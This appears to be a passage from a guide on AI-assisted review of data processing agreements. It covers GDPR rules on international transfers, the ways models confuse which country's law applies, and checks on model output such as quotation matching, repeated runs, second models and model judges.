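Even a perfect completeness check shows only that a DPA contains the required clauses. For example, Amaral and colleagues' checklist requires a DPA to state the types of personal data. Suppose the payroll DPA lists "names and employee numbers", but the vendor's support staff can also see salaries and bank details. The DPA passes this check because it lists types of data, even though the list is incomplete. The 2023 study's check would not cover the list, because its 19 provisions do not include the purpose of the processing or the types of data.

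To find such an error, someone has to compare the DPA with the service the company actually uses. The order form might include an optional analytics module, or the vendor's settings might show that support staff have access to every field. A contract review system can consider these sources only if it receives them.

DataGrail, which sells privacy-management software, published a study at the end of May 2026 suggesting that incomplete disclosure is common among AI vendors. It reviewed documents from 2,400 popular business software providers that advertise AI features. LaCasse reports for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that 63.6% of these providers failed to disclose processing by another AI provider.

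The figure can't be generalized to all vendors because the sample included only companies that promote their AI features. It is unclear which documents DataGrail checked. LaCasse calls them "data protection assessments", while DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, calls them DPAs. Barber says the data come from DataGrail's own investigations and sampling. He also recommends that companies keep an inventory of their systems and the subprocessors behind them, advice that could benefit DataGrail because it sells privacy software.

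Still, the finding points to an error that better extraction can't fix. If a vendor uses three AI subprocessors but names only one, a system that copies out the list will miss the other two, even though its recall on the document is 100%. The omission may not be deliberate. Barber thinks that vendors often don't know all the subprocessors their own suppliers use, and that new features can appear faster than legal teams update the documents.

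Elena Maran, who founded the consultancy Alethesis AI, advises companies to ask vendors explicitly whether they use subprocessors and what technology is involved. A written "no" is more useful than a missing entry in a list, because the customer can hold the vendor to it. The review system can also compare the DPA with the vendor's public subprocessor list and product announcements. If the vendor advertises a new AI assistant but names no AI provider, a person should ask who supplies the model. The missing name doesn't prove a problem, because the vendor may run its own model.

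### The payroll vendor's new support company

Suppose the payroll vendor's email arrives on Monday, November 30, 2026. It gives the support company's trade name, says that its staff in India will view payroll data in Ireland, and sets a deadline of 10 days for objections. The form with the six questions would look like this:

| Question | Answer in the email | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | A trade name | Legal name, address and contact person |
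| What data will it see? | "Payroll data" | Which fields its staff can open |
| For what purpose? | Customer support | Whether anyone will use the conversations to train AI |
| From where? | India, with servers in Ireland | Which rules apply to access from India |
| Under which contract? | No answer | Whether the company has accepted the same duties as the vendor |
| By when can the retailer object? | In 10 days | Whether the DPA's 30-day period still applies |

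"Payroll data" could cover many kinds of information. In a similar example, Amaral and colleagues list birth dates, marital status, sick leave records and scanned identity documents. Sick leave records reveal information about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the retailer has good reason to investigate further. It might find that support staff don't need these records. The vendor could then hide those fields, which would reduce the risk without preventing support.

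The December 10 deadline in the email is probably wrong. Unless the amended DPA allows the vendor to shorten the 30-day period immediately, the retailer has until December 30 to object. A system that copies the date from the email would give the reviewer a deadline 20 days too early. The retailer should still try to reply by December 10, to avoid an argument about which period applies.

The retailer may not need to object. If its DPA forbids access from outside the EU without written consent, like clause 14 in the earlier example, the vendor can't treat the retailer's silence as permission for the staff in India to access the data.

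The answer therefore depends partly on location. A system that records only where the vendor stores the data would enter "Ireland" and report no change, even though people in India will read the data on their screens.

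## Recognising which country's law applies

Contract software often has a single field for "jurisdiction". For a payroll vendor's contract, that field might contain "Ireland", which could mean the country whose law the parties chose, the country whose courts hear their disputes, or the country where the servers are.

### Six questions behind one field

At least six questions about location can matter, and each can have a different answer. Suppose the payroll contract contains an Irish governing-law clause and sends disputes to arbitration in London:

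| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the parties choose? | Irish law | Governing-law clause |
| Where is the court or the seat of arbitration? | London | Disputes clause |
| Where does the vendor store the data? | Ireland | DPA or security annex |
| From where can people view the data? | Ireland and, soon, India | Vendor's notice, or the vendor itself |
| Where do the employees live? | Germany | Retailer's staff records |
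| Which rules apply whatever the contract provides? | GDPR and German employment law, among others | Legislation, applied to the facts above |

(The seat of an arbitration is its legal home. Courts there can supervise the proceedings, even if the hearings take place elsewhere.)

The first and last questions are easy to confuse. *Governing law* is the law the parties choose for their contract, while *mandatory law* applies whatever they choose. The EU's Rome I Regulation generally lets companies choose any country's law, but if everything else about a deal is in one country, that country's mandatory rules still apply. For example, German law doesn't let a party exclude in advance its liability for intentional harm. Two German companies with a purely German deal can't avoid this rule by choosing English law.

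The GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The German retailer's payroll data would therefore fall under the GDPR even if New York law governed the contract.

Researchers use "jurisdiction" in different senses too. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, counts only the wrong court or venue as a "jurisdiction error". *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for answers that import law from the wrong court, agency or legal system. If a vendor advertises a low rate of jurisdiction errors, a buyer should ask which kind it measured.

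### How a correct answer can miss the problem

Governing law was one of the easier clauses to extract in the CUAD tests, so a review system will probably extract the Irish governing-law clause correctly. If the playbook accepts the law of any EU country, the system will correctly mark the clause as compliant, but this check doesn't cover where people can view the data from.

Adding that question to the list helps only if the document contains the answer. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in Zurich and adds 40 Swiss employees to the payroll system. Swiss data protection law now matters, although the contract has not changed. The support company could also move some staff to another country without amending anything. A text comparison would miss both changes, so the system would need the retailer's staff records or an answer from the vendor.

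### What models assume when nobody names a country

If the answer to a question depends on the country but the question doesn't name one, a model can ask which country is meant, compare several, answer in general terms, or pick one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured how often models pick one. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, and gave them to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

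Each model received every prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each described. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

The table shows how often the models described American rules in answer to English prompts and Chinese rules in answer to Chinese ones. The first two rows are calculated from the separate results for American and Chinese models.

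| Instruction | English prompt, US rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 24% | about 51% |
| Be helpful and concise | about 25% | about 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without added instructions, about 72% of the English answers compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to give one answer eliminated most of these responses and roughly tripled the share of answers based on US rules. The instruction made much less difference in Chinese, because the models already used Chinese rules about half the time without it. All seven models, whether American or Chinese, used US rules more often in English and Chinese rules more often in Chinese.

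The prompts were only a few words long and concerned public services and rights, such as taxes, health care and protection at work. A contract contains addresses, currencies and often the names of statutes, which give a model much more evidence of the country. The percentages therefore don't show how often a contract review system would assume the wrong one.

The effect of the single-answer instruction still matters because review systems often have to fill in a form with one value per field. A form that requires a country and has no "unknown" option similarly pushes the model to name one. Language is also a poor clue in business, since a German retailer and an Irish vendor may well write their contract in English. A company can check for this problem by running the same notice through its system in English and in German and confirming that the locations are the same.

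### Keeping three countries apart

Models can also confuse countries even when the countries are named. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the same facts and asked for the legal outcome in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

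The benchmark has 6,149 questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, divided into three tasks. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question about one named country. In the second, it chooses between options that each give conclusions for all three countries. In the third, it gets a pool of conclusions, some of them wrong, and has to match one to each country. The answer counts as correct only if all three matches are right.

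| Model | One named country | Pick a complete set | Match all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Picking a complete set is easier than matching because one obvious error rules out a whole option. A model can therefore find the right set without being able to identify every country in it.

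Yang and colleagues conclude that models often recognise plausible outcomes but attach them to the wrong country. This fits the results for Llama, which correctly matched 78% of the Californian conclusions, 66% of the German ones and 42% of the Chinese ones. It often got one or two countries right and the rest wrong.

GPT-5.6 was right about each of the three countries 47% to 51% of the time and about all three together 43.7% of the time, so it got all three wrong on at least 42% of the questions. If it had only swapped two countries, it would usually have got the third right. GPT-5.6's and Gemini's scores for citing the correct legal sources also fell by half between the second and third tasks, while Claude's barely changed.

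One possible explanation is that many of their answers were incomplete or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answer and the legal sources. It would therefore be surprising if the successors of those two models had become so much worse at telling the three countries apart.

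The same selection makes the near-perfect scores less impressive, because it removed questions on which the three models disagreed. Legal professionals reviewed the remaining answers but couldn't restore the difficult cases the filter had dropped.

Whatever caused the low scores, leading models ranged from 40.5% to 86.9%, so success in one question format doesn't guarantee success in another. Asking about one named country at a time and combining the answers with ordinary software is safer. A lawyer should still check the legal sources, because even on questions about a single country, the first five models in the table scored only between 46 and 68 out of 100 for citations.

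CrossLex gives the model a list of countries to consider. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), a set of Canadian legal questions, similarly adds "I am in" and the name of the province to each query. Neither test measures whether a model would identify by itself that a support company in India raises a question about data transfers.

### EU rules on sending data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The law doesn't define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must be met:

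1. The GDPR applies to the sender's processing of the data.
2. The sender discloses the data to another controller or processor, or makes them available in some other way.
3. The recipient is outside the EEA, even if the GDPR already applies to it.

A company that wants to make a transfer has three options. The simplest is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission recognises that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra safeguards.

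If there is no such decision, most companies use *standard contractual clauses*, which the Commission writes and the sender and recipient both sign. Groups of companies can use binding corporate rules instead, and the GDPR also allows codes of conduct and certification. The sender must still assess whether local law, including rules on government access to data, allows the recipient to keep its promises. If the clauses alone don't give protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, the sender must add other measures, and if those aren't enough, it must stop the transfer.

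The last option is a list of exceptions for specific situations, such as sending a guest's details to a hotel abroad. These exceptions are poorly suited to a support team that needs access every day.

A review system that only checks whether a contract mentions standard clauses can miss that the clauses don't fit the transfer. The clauses come in several modules, and a transfer between processors needs different safeguards from a transfer by a controller. The 2021 clauses are also meant for recipients whose processing doesn't already fall under the GDPR. In 2023, the EDPB noted that the Commission was developing another set for recipients whose processing does. The system should record which module the parties signed and who signed it.

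### The uncertain status of the United States

The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). For an American vendor that hasn't joined, the customer needs standard clauses or another safeguard. A table that lists the United States simply as "adequate" would therefore be wrong for many vendors.

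The framework is the third of its kind. The EU's highest court annulled the first two, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield, because of US surveillance laws and a lack of legal remedies, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, a group that campaigns for privacy rights. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chair, brought both cases.

The current framework has survived one challenge. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's July 2023 decision. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, was still waiting for a ruling from the higher court in November 2026.

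On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court added to the uncertainty by deciding in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb wants the European Commission to withdraw its decision, which by noyb's count relies on the FTC in 259 places. In July, the EDPB asked the European Commission for a review.

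US and EU officials defended the framework at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect from the ruling. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission called the matter an "ongoing assessment" and said the ruling doesn't affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. Schrems told reporters in August that his team was drafting a new challenge, but Duball reports that Schrems hadn't yet filed it.

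The framework remains valid for now, but a court could annul it, as happened to its two predecessors. A company should therefore record which transfer tool each vendor relies on and when someone last checked it. If the framework is annulled, the company can then list the affected vendors immediately instead of rereading every contract.

### Viewing payroll data from India

The payroll vendor's notice describes access from India to data that stay on servers in Ireland. According to the EDPB, remote access from outside the EEA, including for support work, can be a transfer even if the data are only displayed on a screen. In an example almost identical to the payroll case, the EDPB treats it as a transfer when a company outside the EU, acting as a processor for EU customers, opens data stored in the EU to provide support.

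Suppose the payroll vendor is an Irish company. The GDPR applies to its processing, it makes the data available to another processor, and that processor is in India, so all three conditions are met. But a small change in the facts can change the answer:

| Who views the data from India? | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|
| A separate support company based in India | Yes |
| An Indian subsidiary of the vendor | Yes, if it acts as a separate processor |
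| An employee of the vendor on a business trip | No, but the vendor must still consider the risks of access from India |

The retailer can't yet tell whether the trade name in the vendor's email belongs to an independent company or to a subsidiary of the vendor.

A vendor that keeps all its data and staff in the EU may still be subject to another country's law. In one EDPB example, an EU processor has a foreign parent company, but nobody outside the EU can access the data, so hiring the processor isn't a transfer. However, a foreign law might require the processor to give data to that country's authorities, which would be a transfer. The customer has to consider this before signing. A system that reads only the contract could miss the risk, because the contract would promise to process data only in the EU but might not say who owns the vendor.

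India had no adequacy decision as of early 2026, according to The Hans India's *Data, Trade and Diplomacy*. The EU and India concluded negotiations on a trade agreement in January 2026 but had not signed it by September 11, according to the European Commission. Even once signed, a trade agreement is not an adequacy decision. The retailer should check the Commission's list again on the day it decides.

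Without an adequacy decision, the vendor will probably need standard clauses with the support company. The sender has to justify the transfer, as a dispute involving the European Investment Bank shows. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, refused the bank's request to transfer data to India. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *A Curious Case of EDPS's Refusal* suggests one reason may have been that India's 2023 data protection act was not yet in force. But according to the website Creative First, the supervisor explained that it hadn't assessed that act and that the bank had failed to demonstrate appropriate safeguards.

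In the payroll case, the vendor is the sender and has to arrange the safeguards. The retailer is also responsible, because the vendor acts on its behalf. The retailer should ask for the signed clauses, the vendor's assessment of Indian law, and a description of any extra protection, such as limits on which fields the support staff can open.

Until these documents arrive, the retailer should withhold consent if the DPA requires it, and otherwise object before the deadline. The new support company is a material change, even though the email calls it administrative and the data stay on the Irish servers.

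### Recording locations and asking about missing ones

The most direct remedy is to replace the single "jurisdiction" field with a required field for each of the six questions. Each field should record a value, its source and the date when someone last confirmed it. The source matters because "Ireland" in a governing-law clause is no evidence of where anyone stores data. The fields also need an "unknown" option so the model doesn't have to guess.

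The language model can extract the locations, and an ordinary program can then apply fixed rules:

1. If a required location is unknown, the item is material.
2. If people can store or view data in a country that a lawyer hasn't approved for this vendor and purpose, the item is material.
3. If the country is approved, the program checks that the recorded transfer tool is still valid.

The first rule would flag many notices, since vendors often leave out where their support staff work. A company can reduce the number by keeping a record for each vendor and asking for missing locations once, instead of with every notice. The system can send the question automatically: "From which countries can your staff or subcontractors open our data?" The item should remain material until the vendor answers.

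Wang and Suresh also recommend that a model ask for the location if it is missing, or state at the start which country its answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions can annoy users. In contract review, the company can limit the questions to facts that could change the label. For example, the system needs the location from which support staff view salaries, but probably not the place where the vendor prints its brochures.

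Checking that a legal source exists won't catch an answer based on the wrong country's law. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that such an answer "may be true somewhere else", so the source can be real and on topic. They illustrate the general problem with someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. One rule sets a 30-day limit, but another gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so a model could cite the first rule accurately and still give the wrong deadline.

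Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the country, the date and other relevant facts alongside each legal claim. Evaluators would then judge whether the system was right to answer, narrow its answer, ask for more information or decline. A system that declined every question would also score badly, because it would withhold information the user could rely on. They have tried the method only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so it remains unclear how well it works on the output of real systems.

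A company can run a simpler test on its own documents. It could take 40 old vendor notices for which it knows the support staff's location, remove every reference to that location from 20 of them, and run all 40 through the system. The system should enter "unknown" for the 20 edited notices and the correct country for the others. If it enters "Ireland" for an edited notice because the servers are there, it has made the same mistake that would have let the payroll vendor's email through.

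## Automatic checks on the system's answers

Testing a system on old notices measures how often it makes errors, but not whether a new answer is right. Software can check each new answer before anyone relies on it. Most of these checks use few resources, but each catches only some kinds of error.

### Matching quotations to the source

A company can require the system to support every answer with an exact quotation and use an ordinary program to check that the quotation appears in the document. If the system reports a liability cap and quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the contract, the program rejects the answer.

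The program has to tolerate small differences between the two texts it compares, such as line breaks. The system described in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal references from court judgments, converts both texts to lowercase and removes everything except letters and digits. That is suitable for case names but risky for contracts, because "1.5%" and "15%" both become "15". A contract checker should ignore spacing but keep the punctuation inside numbers.

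Some systems return only passages copied from the source, so they cannot invent wording, though they can still return the wrong passage. One example is VerbatimRAG, an open-source tool described in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026).

A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the captured text. For this reason, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in legal briefs, treats altered quotations and misrepresented content as separate errors. If the system quotes the 30-day notice period from clause 7 of the payroll DPA but stops before "subject to clause 14", the quotation still passes the check. A quotation also passes if a later amendment replaced the sentence or the scanning software misread a digit in it. If the system answers "no such clause", there is no quotation to check, so this check can't detect an overlooked clause.

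### Fixed formats and rules across fields

Many systems return their answers in a form with fixed fields. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of such systems, requires them to give the page and position of every value and to return an empty value wherever the document contains no answer. A program can confirm that no field is missing, that date fields contain dates, and that the label is one of those allowed.

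An answer can pass a format check and still contain wrong values. In one example from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a model turned an age range of "15 to 35 years" into "25 to 35", and the result passed. *VAREX* (2026) found that format failures were the main problem only in very small models. In somewhat larger ones, the main problems were misread, invented and missing values. A company that uses a leading model can therefore expect few format failures, but their absence does not show that the answers are accurate.

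Rules that connect several fields catch more errors than rules that check one field at a time. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes three layers of checks: whether the output has the right structure, whether each value appears in the source text, and whether the amounts add up. A program can check contract dates in a similar way, for example by adding the DPA's 30-day notice period to the date of the payroll vendor's email and flagging the email's earlier deadline as a mismatch. If the system also took the notice period from the email, the two wrong values would match and pass the check.

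### Asking the same question again

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a company can ask several times and send the item to a person if the answers differ. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how informative this check is on ContractNLI, a collection of non-disclosure agreements. The model decides whether each agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 standard statements about matters such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information.

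The study covers nine language models and Jev, a program that chooses between given options and writes no text. Zhang and colleagues picked one statement for each of 30 contracts and presented it in four layouts:

- on its own;
- with all 17 statements visible, but asking only about the chosen one;
- asking about all 17, with the chosen one first;
- asking about all 17, with the chosen one last.

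They used each layout three times, which gave 12 answers per statement.

| Model | All 12 right | Same wrong answer 12 times | Answers varied or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Jev | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
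| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 17 | 2 | 11 |

Astra and Jev were the most consistent models, but their consistent answers were wrong more often than Sonnet's. Each gave the same answer throughout for 28 of the 30 statements, and six of those answers were wrong for Astra and five for Jev. Sonnet was consistent on 25 statements and wrong on one of those.

Many of the changes did not show up in the average scores. When the other 16 statements were visible, the smaller Qwen model changed nine of its 90 answers. Four went from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong label to another, so its accuracy stayed the same. Haiku changed 14 of 90 answers when the chosen statement moved from first to last, and 12 of those changes were for the worse. A company should therefore test its system with the layout it uses in practice.

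Zhang and colleagues then gave four of the models one statement from each of 93 more contracts, again with 12 answers per statement. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Contracts with 12 identical answers | Identical answers that were right | Answers that were right on the other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 79.8% | about 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 85.7% | about 56% |
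| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 88.9% | about 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92.1% | about 51% |

When a model's answers varied, they were wrong about half the time or more, so disagreement is a good reason to involve a person. Agreement is a weaker reason to leave the person out. Even Sonnet was wrong on six of the 76 contracts where it never changed its answer. (The study scores answers against existing labels, so a few of these steady errors may be faults in the labels.)

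Repeating a request reveals only mistakes that vary between runs. If a model misses a certain clause on half its runs, three runs will all miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If it misreads the clause in the same way on every run, more runs will not reveal the mistake. The clearest example was Gemini 3.5 Flash, to which Zhang and colleagues sent the same request 12 times for each of the original 30 statements. It never changed its answer to any statement, including the five it got wrong.

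Changing the layout between runs sometimes exposes a mistake that a model would otherwise repeat. Sonnet repeated the same wrong answer on five statements when the requests were identical, but on only one when the layout varied. The other three models improved little or not at all.

Majority voting did not help much either. Taking the majority of three answers tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, with all the changes small enough to be due to chance.

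Majority voting is also the wrong way to combine answers when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a model finds a hidden exclusivity clause on only 30% of its runs. A single run misses the clause 70% of the time, and a majority vote of three runs misses it 78% of the time, because two of the three have to find it. If the company sends the contract to a person whenever at least one of the three runs finds the clause, the miss rate falls to 34%.

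On hard questions, older models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1 gave to individual graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate.

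Asking the opposite question can expose errors that repeating the same question does not. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of asking a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without an answer key. In a contract, the pair might be "the vendor needs our consent" and "the vendor can go ahead without our consent". The check misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

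### Asking a different model

A second model may flag items that the first one misses. Suppose two models each miss 10% of material items, and the company sends an item to a person if either model flags it. If the models' errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of material items (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same items, the second model adds nothing and the miss rate stays at 10%.

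Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for the rate of shared errors, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 10% error rate, the chance that both are wrong on the same item is 1% + 9% × r, where r is the correlation between their errors. The benefit of a second model therefore depends heavily on r.

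Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

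Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task close to contract review, in which models decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The reference answers are the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

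Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different families on a mixture of general questions. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. This was about two and a half times the number of shared failures expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

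The table applies these correlations to the example of two models that each miss 10% of material items.

| Correlation between errors | Source of the figure | Items both models miss, per 1,000 material items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 10 |
| 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 33 |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 45 |
| 0.46 | Chen, different families | 51 |
| 1 | Identical errors | 100 |

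None of these studies measured missed contract clauses, so the figures are only a rough guide. Based on them, a second model might cut misses by half or two thirds. That is a worthwhile reduction, but smaller than the 90% expected if the two models missed clauses independently.

Choosing a second model from a different developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal activity to see which claims they treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also matters, and a more different model may be less accurate. A company should run both models on its own labelled contracts and count the items that both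 miss.

People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from reading contracts, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a second model is as good a check as a second lawyer.

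### Using a model as judge

A second model can review the first model's answer instead of answering the question itself, but shared errors are a problem here too. Kim and colleagues found that a reviewing model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer of the real errors in model answers than people did.

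A judge can also rely too much on the information it receives. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document that a later one has replaced. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement. The judges saw summaries of both documents, and in some tests also a line from a record of which documents were in force. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as current:

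| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the first three models, but also brought back false alarms about documents still in force. A list of contract amendments can be incomplete in the same way. It is safer to have the judge compare the texts without seeing the list, have an ordinary program check the list separately, and send the item to a person if either finds a problem.

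Letting a second model correct answers is riskier than letting it only flag them. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers ContractNLI questions, has two models reread the evidence without seeing the first answer, and can then replace that answer. In 800 runs, the first version corrected about 33 wrong answers but changed about 34 right answers to wrong ones. A revised version kept the original answer whenever one of the independent readings contradicted the proposed replacement. This rule prevented 40 of 46 new errors but also blocked 25 of 40 corrections, and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.4%. For most of the wrong answers, none of the readings had produced the right one, so the system could not have chosen it. A person who reviews the disagreements instead can find an answer that neither model proposed.

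Giving models opposing roles can reduce invented clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli had one copy of a small Gemma model challenge each extracted clause, another defend it using only quotations from the contract, and others search the contract and decide. This cut invented clauses by 45% on 120 contracts. They chose this model because it had the worst overall score at the start, so a stronger model might improve less.

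### Translating a contract into logic

Formal logic can prove that two clauses conflict. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool that does this for agreements to buy companies. A person first matches each clause to a standard text block and fills in the names, amounts and dates. The tool turns the blocks into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. If no such values exist, the solver returns a small set of conditions that can't all be true, and ContractCheck shows the clauses they came from.

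In one example contract, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris, but under a later clause the bakery already belongs to a bank as security for a debt. Eva can't transfer what the bank owns, so the solver reports a conflict between the two clauses. The tool can also find conflicts between deadlines. In the same contract, compensation for a broken warranty can fall due on day 71, although the right to claim it ends on day 70.

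Khoja and colleagues also planted five inconsistencies in a standard agreement of about 11,300 words in German and English. In one, a clause set the minimum compensation at €20,000, while another capped all compensation at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller would never have to pay anything. ContractCheck found all five, and each check took at most 30 milliseconds.

The translation takes the most work, because someone has to encode the contract by hand and a lawyer has to confirm that each block means the same as the clause. The solver can't detect translation mistakes, because it checks only the encoded version. It also can't find conflicts in clauses for which no block exists, and Khoja and colleagues don't claim that the tool finds every inconsistency in a contract. They are working on software to automate the translation, but using a language model for this could reintroduce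 the reading errors that the logic was supposed to avoid.

Encoding every vendor notice would therefore make little sense, but a company might once encode a template that it uses in hundreds of deals. Even then, a contract can be consistent but bad, for example if a DPA gives only 10 days' notice in every clause.

### Showing possible conflicts to a lawyer

A language model can also suggest conflicts for a lawyer to judge. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links paragraphs if one refers to the other or if their wording is similar. GPT-4.1 uses these links to look for contradictions. The lawyer sees the two passages together, quoted word for word, even if they are 40 pages apart, and marks each case as a real contradiction, a false one or an exception.

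Sante and colleagues planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. ContraVis found 15 of the 20, and GPT-4.1 without ContraVis's links found eight. ContraVis also raised 13 other alarms, and GPT-4.1 raised six. The test somewhat favours ContraVis, because the researchers used the same kind of links to decide where to plant the contradictions.

Three lawyers from one Brazilian firm then tried the system for about 30 minutes each. All three found the evidence easy to interpret, but only one said they would use the system in their own work. One pointed out that it sometimes presented a rule and its exception as a contradiction. The sessions show that lawyers can work with this kind of display and what they would change about it, but nobody measured whether it helps them catch more errors.

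### Questions that nobody asked

All these checks test answers to the questions someone chose to include, so they can miss a problem that no question covers. Suppose the retailer's system is set up to extract where the payroll vendor stores the data, but not who can view it. The system correctly answers "Ireland", and the answer passes every check: the quotation matches the source, the form is valid, 12 repeated runs and a second model give the same answer, and no other clause contradicts it. The system can then mark the email as routine without reporting that support staff in India can view the data.

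## Deciding what a person sees and measuring what is missed

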